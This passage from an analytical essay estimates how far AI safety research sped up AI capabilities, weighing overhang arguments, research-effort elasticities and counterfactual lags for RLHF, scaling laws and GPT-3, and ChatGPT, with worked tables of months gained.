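Other critics say that Ngo never establishes the comparison his thesis needs. One, commenting on the first essay, *What just happened?*, asks what the balance between alignment and capabilities would have been without any public attempt at alignment research. Another suspects that weak AI was much easier to improve than to align, and that drawing attention to powerful AI was bound to make some people race to build it. Ngo concedes that he can't reliably evaluate such alternatives. He has shown that safety researchers were closely involved, so we know whose work the comparison should exclude, but not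 how many months AI would have been delayed without it.

His point about who would have replaced whom fits the general assistants of 2022 well, but not the basic recipe for RLHF, the scaling-law formulas or step-by-step grading. The nearest independent work on each of those three came from people with no evident connection to the safety community, so someone else would have developed them even if no one in that community had.

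### Does a head start grow?

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* argues that even a small early gain can have large effects later. Progress in a research direction often follows an S-shaped curve, which looks exponential until the direction is exhausted. A slight rise near the beginning of the curve grows into a very wide gap between the old curve and the new one.

But the gap that widens is the difference in ability on a given date. Counterfactual acceleration is the difference in dates for a given ability, and on an exponential curve that stays the same:

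**lead in months = doubling time × log₂(improvement)**

Suppose AI systems can manage 10-minute tasks, this length doubles every seven months, and a new technique raises it to 11 minutes. The technique puts progress ahead by 7 × log₂(1.1) months, or about one month. Three years later, the systems can manage tasks of 388 minutes instead of 353. The gap has grown from one minute to 35, but a world without the technique would still be about one month behind.

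The same is true even if AI helps build better AI and progress keeps getting faster. As long as the speed of progress depends only on how good AI already is, the slower world goes through the same stages at the same speeds, one month later. Ngo and Conjecture are right that early gains in ability compound, but compounding alone does not turn a one-month lead into a one-year lead.

The lead shrinks if something outside AI research speeds up progress. If cheaper chips cut the doubling time from seven months to 3.6 on the same date in both worlds, the 10% advantage would be worth only about half a month. If better AI caused the same speed-up, the slower world would reach it a month late and the lead would stay at a month. The lead could also disappear if a research direction is exhausted and the next one begins on a date that doesn't depend on the first.

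A lead grows only if the early gain changes the conditions for later work. ChatGPT may have done this by drawing in investors and starting a race between companies. If a world without ChatGPT had spent less on AI at every stage, it would have fallen further behind each month until something else, perhaps GPT-4, set off a similar boom. The compounding argument is therefore strongest for techniques that led to new money or competitors. It gives little reason to raise estimates for techniques that only made models somewhat better.

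### Overhangs

One participant in the discussion of *What just happened?* carefully defends the overhang argument, that going faster now leaves less unused potential and so slows progress later. The participant accepts that early work brings powerful AI closer, but values the extra months that governments and safety researchers would have with almost dangerous systems, when much of their work becomes easier.

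Christiano has applied the argument to inputs other than scaling. He thought that if people neglected RLHF, they would underestimate AI and then catch up abruptly. He also described low investment in agents built from language models as "dry tinder", because companies would quickly make all the easy improvements once the incentives rose.

Ngo replies that safety researchers have used this reasoning to defend speeding up algorithms, investment, public awareness and efforts to get more out of existing models. People working on AI policy have also helped foreign researchers get American visas, and some have considered starting a Europe-wide AI project. He calls this pattern a "bottleneck of the gaps", meaning that the factor supposedly going to limit later progress is whichever one nobody in the safety community has yet chosen to speed up.

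Suppose a powerful system needs better software, more money and more chips, and that all three would be ready in 2030. Bringing only one of them forward by a year changes nothing, because the system still needs the other two. People working on each could truthfully say that their own contribution made no difference. But if all three groups succeed, the system arrives in 2029, so, as with the two laboratories, that defence fails for the groups taken together.

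Another participant answers that the inputs are connected, so an honest explanation will often move from one to another. The defender adds that hardware was always the main concern, whereas Ngo describes it as a fallback position. Hardware is the most plausible example of a limit that safety researchers didn't control. But Ngo thinks even this version of the argument looks weak, because AI's success has attracted enormous investment in chips and data centres. He notes that Situational Awareness, an investment firm with close ties to the safety community, put $400 million into relieving a bottleneck in chip production.

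One commenter who used to find the overhang argument extremely convincing now doubts that delaying the boom in language models by four years would have made later progress much faster. A rough calculation supports this doubt. If the cost of computing halves every two years, the same budget buys four times as much compute after a four-year delay. Developers have been increasing their training compute about 4.1-fold a year, so cheaper chips would make up for about one of the four lost years. Developers would make up more of the lost time if they had also become willing to raise their budgets much faster than they actually did.

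Some safety researchers now expect AI systems to improve their own software very quickly without needing more chips. Ngo does not, but he says that anyone who does can no longer rely on hardware to slow progress. The defender disagrees, since the process would still run more slowly on fewer chips. Another commenter accepts that in principle but doubts it helped in practice. They expect the self-improvement within two or three years, while hardware spending is rising fastest, so efforts to use up spare computing power would have come at almost the worst possible time.

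*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* makes the more basic objection that there is no clear line between removing an overhang and discovering a new capability. Chain-of-thought prompting revealed what existing models could do, but it also gave laboratories a behavior to train into later ones. If the technique had arrived later, they would still have had to do that training.

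## Adding up the estimates

Judging techniques one at a time requires guessing what would have replaced each one. Paul Christiano has offered a shortcut that needs only the number of people working on safety. In a discussion with Dan Hendrycks, he guessed that 10% more people working on capabilities would speed up AI progress by about 3%. If 10% of all researchers worked on safety without worrying about side effects, he expected them to speed up progress by less than 1%, because they wouldn't be trying to. He called this a rough argument and said people should look at the facts of each case.

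### The effort-share estimate

Adding 10% more researchers gains much less than 10% because their experiments compete for the same chips and some of their work overlaps. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models the overlap with a "stepping-on-toes parameter", λ. The speed of progress is proportional to research effort raised to the power λ, so if λ is below 1, doubling the effort less than doubles the speed. Economists call such an exponent an elasticity. Christiano's first guess implies a value for it:

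**1.1^λ = 1.03, so λ = log 1.03 ÷ log 1.1 ≈ 0.31**

With this elasticity, twice as many researchers would make progress only 24% faster.

Other researchers have used higher values. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation, draws on a figure of about 0.4 for human work on the chess program Stockfish, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 0.75 for technological progress in general. With those values, 10% more researchers would speed up progress by 3.9% or 7.4%. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) says AI progress would probably slow dramatically if there were ten times fewer researchers. With a value of 0.31, progress would fall to about half its present speed, and with 0.75 to less than a fifth. Either slowdown could count as dramatic, so this judgement is compatible with both values.

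To apply this to safety research, let *S* be the number of safety researchers and *N* the number of other AI researchers. Let *e* be what a typical safety researcher adds to capabilities, as a fraction of what another researcher adds:

**speed with safety research ÷ speed without it = (1 + e × S ÷ N)^λ**

If safety researchers are 10% of the workforce, there is one for every nine other researchers. For safety researchers to add less than 1%, *e* must be below about 0.3.

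The real share is smaller than 10%. The LessWrong post *ai safety field growth analysis 2025* puts the number of people in technical safety research at about 600, with another 500 in areas such as policy. For comparison, *GATE* assumes about 50,000 AI researchers in the whole field. One commenter on the post noticed that its author kept revising figures for past years upward, and inferred that the current safety count might be 50% to 100% too low. Another commenter thought capabilities staff were growing by 30% to 40% a year, compared with 21% for technical safety staff, which would mean the safety share is shrinking.

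Safety researchers make up a larger share of staff at the leading companies, where their work is also more likely to reach a product. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of Olson's column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026), she counted about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, but did not define "safety". The total of 11,000 includes people who do no research. It is also probably out of date, since Anthropic alone had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026).

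| Group | Safety researchers per 100 others | Speed-up if *e* is 0.3 | Speed-up if *e* is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole field: 600 safety researchers, 50,000 others | 1.2 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Whole field, with twice as many safety researchers | 2.4 | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| Four companies: 373 safety staff, about 10,600 others | 3.5 | 0.3% | 1.1% |
| The same companies, if half of the others do no research | 7.0 | 0.6% | 2.1% |

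These speed-ups amount to between ten hours and eight days of extra progress a year. Raising the elasticity to 0.75 would increase the largest figure to about 19 days. No plausible headcount gives an acceleration of several months a year, unless each safety researcher contributes far more to capabilities than a capabilities researcher does.

Headcounts are also becoming a worse measure of research effort. Chan and colleagues report that by August 2026, AI systems were completing 26% of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level human supervision. This has little effect on effort-share estimates for the years when RLHF and GPT-3 appeared, but an estimate for 2026 would have to count the computing power that safety teams use as well as their staff.

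### A few ideas and a few people

The main objection to counting heads is that a few ideas produce most of the progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* offers some evidence for this. It estimates that by 2023, better methods let developers match an older type of language model with about 1/3,360 of the compute, a gain of 11.7 doublings. The switch to the transformer accounts for 8.5 of those doublings, and correcting OpenAI's rule for dividing compute between model size and data accounts for another 1.9. Together, these two changes make up 88% of the gain. Most of the smaller changes the researchers tested improved efficiency less than twofold.

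Google researchers invented the transformer, and a DeepMind team corrected OpenAI's scaling rule. If credit were divided equally among the AI researchers working in those years, each team would get a tiny share. The correction was equivalent to a 3.7-fold increase in training compute, or about 11 months of growth at 4.1-fold per year. However, that figure assumes developers had been following OpenAI's rule, and according to the study, it is unclear how many did.

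Christiano's estimate of his own effect also supports the objection. *GATE* cites a count of about 20,000 people who wrote machine-learning papers in 2019. With an elasticity of 0.31, removing one average author would slow progress by about 0.0016%, or roughly half an hour over four years. Christiano thinks he sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent, which is about 200 times as much. If one safety-motivated researcher can differ that much from the average, the average is a poor guide to the effect of a small group of them.

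But a skewed distribution also means that most groups contribute almost nothing, and we can't tell from headcounts whether safety researchers had more than their share of the important ideas. For the 600 in the first row of the table to make the whole field 10% faster, each would have to add as much to capabilities as 30 other researchers. One participant in the discussion with Hendrycks thought some of the most valuable ideas came from safety researchers, and gave human feedback as the main example.

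Christiano replied that any large acceleration by safety-minded people came almost entirely from persuading the field to spend more on larger models, especially through GPT-3. He did not count this as a side effect of safety research, because the people involved were deliberately trying to make a big advance in capabilities. His estimate of less than 1% therefore excludes GPT-3, the project he thinks mattered most.

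### The published estimates

The published figures differ in what they remove from the comparison world and in what they say would have arrived later.

| Estimate | Time gained | What the comparison world lacks | What arrived sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano on his own work, 2017–2020 | A few days | Christiano, but not his colleagues | Powerful AI |
| Christiano on ChatGPT | 1 to 4 weeks | The launch, but not GPT-4 | Powerful AI |
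| Habryka on ChatGPT | 8 to 16 weeks | The launch and the race it started | Powerful AI |
| Habryka on RLHF's part in ChatGPT | 4 to 8 weeks or more | RLHF | Powerful AI |
| A critical 2025 essay on Anthropic's founders | "At least a few years" | OpenAI | A product like ChatGPT |
| A commenter on Ngo's *What just happened?* | At most 24 to 48 months | The safety community | AI in general |

The largest figure is more than 300 times the smallest. Christiano and Oliver Habryka both estimated the effect of the ChatGPT launch, and the midpoints of their ranges differ by a factor of about five. Most of the remaining spread probably comes from people estimating different things. Christiano, for example, estimated a few days of acceleration from his own work and up to four weeks from the launch.

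The estimate also depends on how many people are removed. Christiano counts himself among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI. If each of them had sped up progress by 0.3%, their effects would add up to 30%, or more than 14 months over four years. Removing them all together might have slowed progress even more, since many of them would have filled in for one another. An estimate of a few days for one person is therefore compatible with an estimate of a year or more for a large group.

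The 2025 essay's figure of a "few years" is for OpenAI as a company, and its author calls it a guess. The essay says Dario Amodei and his circle removed most of the obstacles to a product like ChatGPT, but it also acknowledges that Ilya Sutskever officially directed the scaling and that managers with no public commitment to safety took part. Even if the figure is right about OpenAI, it doesn't measure the effect of safety-motivated techniques.

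#### Checking the figures

Christiano's percentage matches his "few days", since 0.3% of four years is 4.4 days. But both figures express the same guess, so their agreement doesn't make either more likely to be right.

Those are also days of research at the 2017 to 2020 pace. In Tadepalli's equations, the level of technology depends on the total research done so far, so a head start is a fixed amount of research, which a larger field completes in less time. With an elasticity of 0.31, a field with ten times as many researchers works about twice as fast. A lead of 4.4 days would then shrink to about two days, provided the field would have grown on the same dates anyway.

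The commenter's estimate of 24 to 48 months is harder to defend. Ngo's essay covers the past decade, so by the basic formula, 24 months would mean that a fifth of the decade's progress depended on the safety community and that nobody would have replaced its work. With an elasticity of 0.31, the community would have had to contribute about as much capabilities research as everyone else combined. For 48 months, it would have had to contribute about four times as much. Safety-minded people could only have had such an effect by other means, such as founding companies or attracting money. The commenter offered the range as an upper limit, and it seems a generous one.

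### When the credit exceeds the total

Accurate estimates for separate causes may not add up to their combined effect. Suppose the ChatGPT launch brought AI forward by four weeks, and that a strong base model, RLHF and a free chat window were each necessary for its success. An analyst who studied each one separately would correctly find that removing it would have lost the full four weeks. Adding the three estimates would give 12 weeks, three times the actual effect.

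Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate the percentage of disease cases due to each cause. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* notes that these percentages can add up to more than 100%. It proposes crediting sets of causes that act together, so that the shares add up to exactly 100%. For ChatGPT, this would mean crediting the whole four weeks to the combination of model, RLHF and chat window. That avoids counting the gain three times, but leaves RLHF's own share unknown.

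Another difficulty is that some causes only bring forward a disease that a person would have developed eventually. *Causal models in epidemiology* explains that the usual formulas cannot account for such cases, and so tend to underestimate how much disease a cause contributes to. If RLHF and GPT-3 were bound to arrive sooner or later, they too only brought forward what would have happened anyway. A formula based only on whether chatbots would exist today without RLHF might show no effect, so estimates of acceleration have to be in units of time.

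As Christiano conceded in the exchange over Habryka's $10 billion, independent influences add up by their variances (the squares of their typical effects), because some of them cancel out. This rule doesn't work for adding up the credit for ChatGPT's ingredients, because the base model, RLHF and the free release all pushed in the same direction and depended on one another.

### A worked illustration

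The table below applies the basic formula to three techniques, multiplying each one's replacement lag by the share of progress that depended on it. It assumes a counterfactual in which safety researchers at every company did unrelated work. The lags follow the earlier comparison of independent discoveries, but the shares are guesses, so the results illustrate how the inputs combine and should not be quoted as measurements.

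| Technique | Lag in months (low, middle, high) | Share of progress (low, middle, high) | Months gained (low, middle, high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF, including its effect through ChatGPT | 3, 6, 12 | 2%, 10%, 25% | 0.1, 0.6, 3.0 |
| Scaling laws and the jump to GPT-3 | 8, 12, 17 | 10%, 25%, 50% | 0.8, 3.0, 8.5 |
| Constitutional training and AI feedback | 3, 6, 9 | 2%, 3%, 5% | 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 |
| Total | | | 0.9, 3.8, 12.0 |

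The shares for RLHF are based on the earlier guess that a quarter of later progress depended on the ChatGPT boom. The high value applies if there would have been no boom without RLHF, the middle value if two-fifths of the boom depended on it, and the low value if supervised training would have done almost as well. For GPT-3, the high value applies if half of the field's progress depended on having a model of that size, and the low value if several smaller jumps would have brought most of the same benefits.

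The inputs are unlikely to all be at their lowest or highest values together. If the errors for the three techniques are independent, their variances add, and the range narrows from 0.9–12 months to about 1.5–10 months. But the same person guessed all the shares, and someone who overrates the importance of GPT-3 may well overrate RLHF too, so the wider range is safer.

The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their middle values, to show which input affects the total most.

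| Input | Total with the low value | Total with the high value | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of progress that depended on the jump to GPT-3 | 2.0 months | 6.8 months | 4.8 months |
| Lag for the jump to GPT-3 | 2.8 months | 5.0 months | 2.3 months |
| Share that depended on RLHF | 3.3 months | 4.7 months | 1.4 months |
| Lag for RLHF | 3.5 months | 4.4 months | 0.9 months |
| Share that depended on AI feedback | 3.7 months | 3.9 months | 0.2 months |
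| Lag for AI feedback | 3.7 months | 3.9 months | 0.2 months |

For each of the first two techniques, the share matters more than the lag. Publication dates and rival projects put some limits on the lag, but we have no comparable evidence about the share. Learning more about how much later progress depended on GPT-3 would therefore improve the total estimate more than any further research into who else was working on RLHF.

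Some of the RLHF delay may already be part of the GPT-3 delay, because OpenAI built InstructGPT on GPT-3. If all of it is, the middle total would fall from 3.8 months to 3.2. The total could instead be too low if the same few outsiders would have had to replace all three techniques, since the lags would then be longer than the table assumes. The gain in the GPT-3 row would be smaller if it accounted for the harm from OpenAI's mistaken advice about data.

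Including GPT-3 in the table adds three months to the middle total, a bigger change than any input makes except GPT-3's own share. Its developers built it partly for safety reasons, but they also wanted a more capable model, as did colleagues with other motives. Without GPT-3, the total is about 0.8 months, or 24 days. Christiano's limit of 1%, applied to the seven years from 2017 to 2023, comes to about 26 days. The two figures are close partly by luck, since both rest on many guesses, but both leave out GPT-3 and so estimate roughly the same thing.
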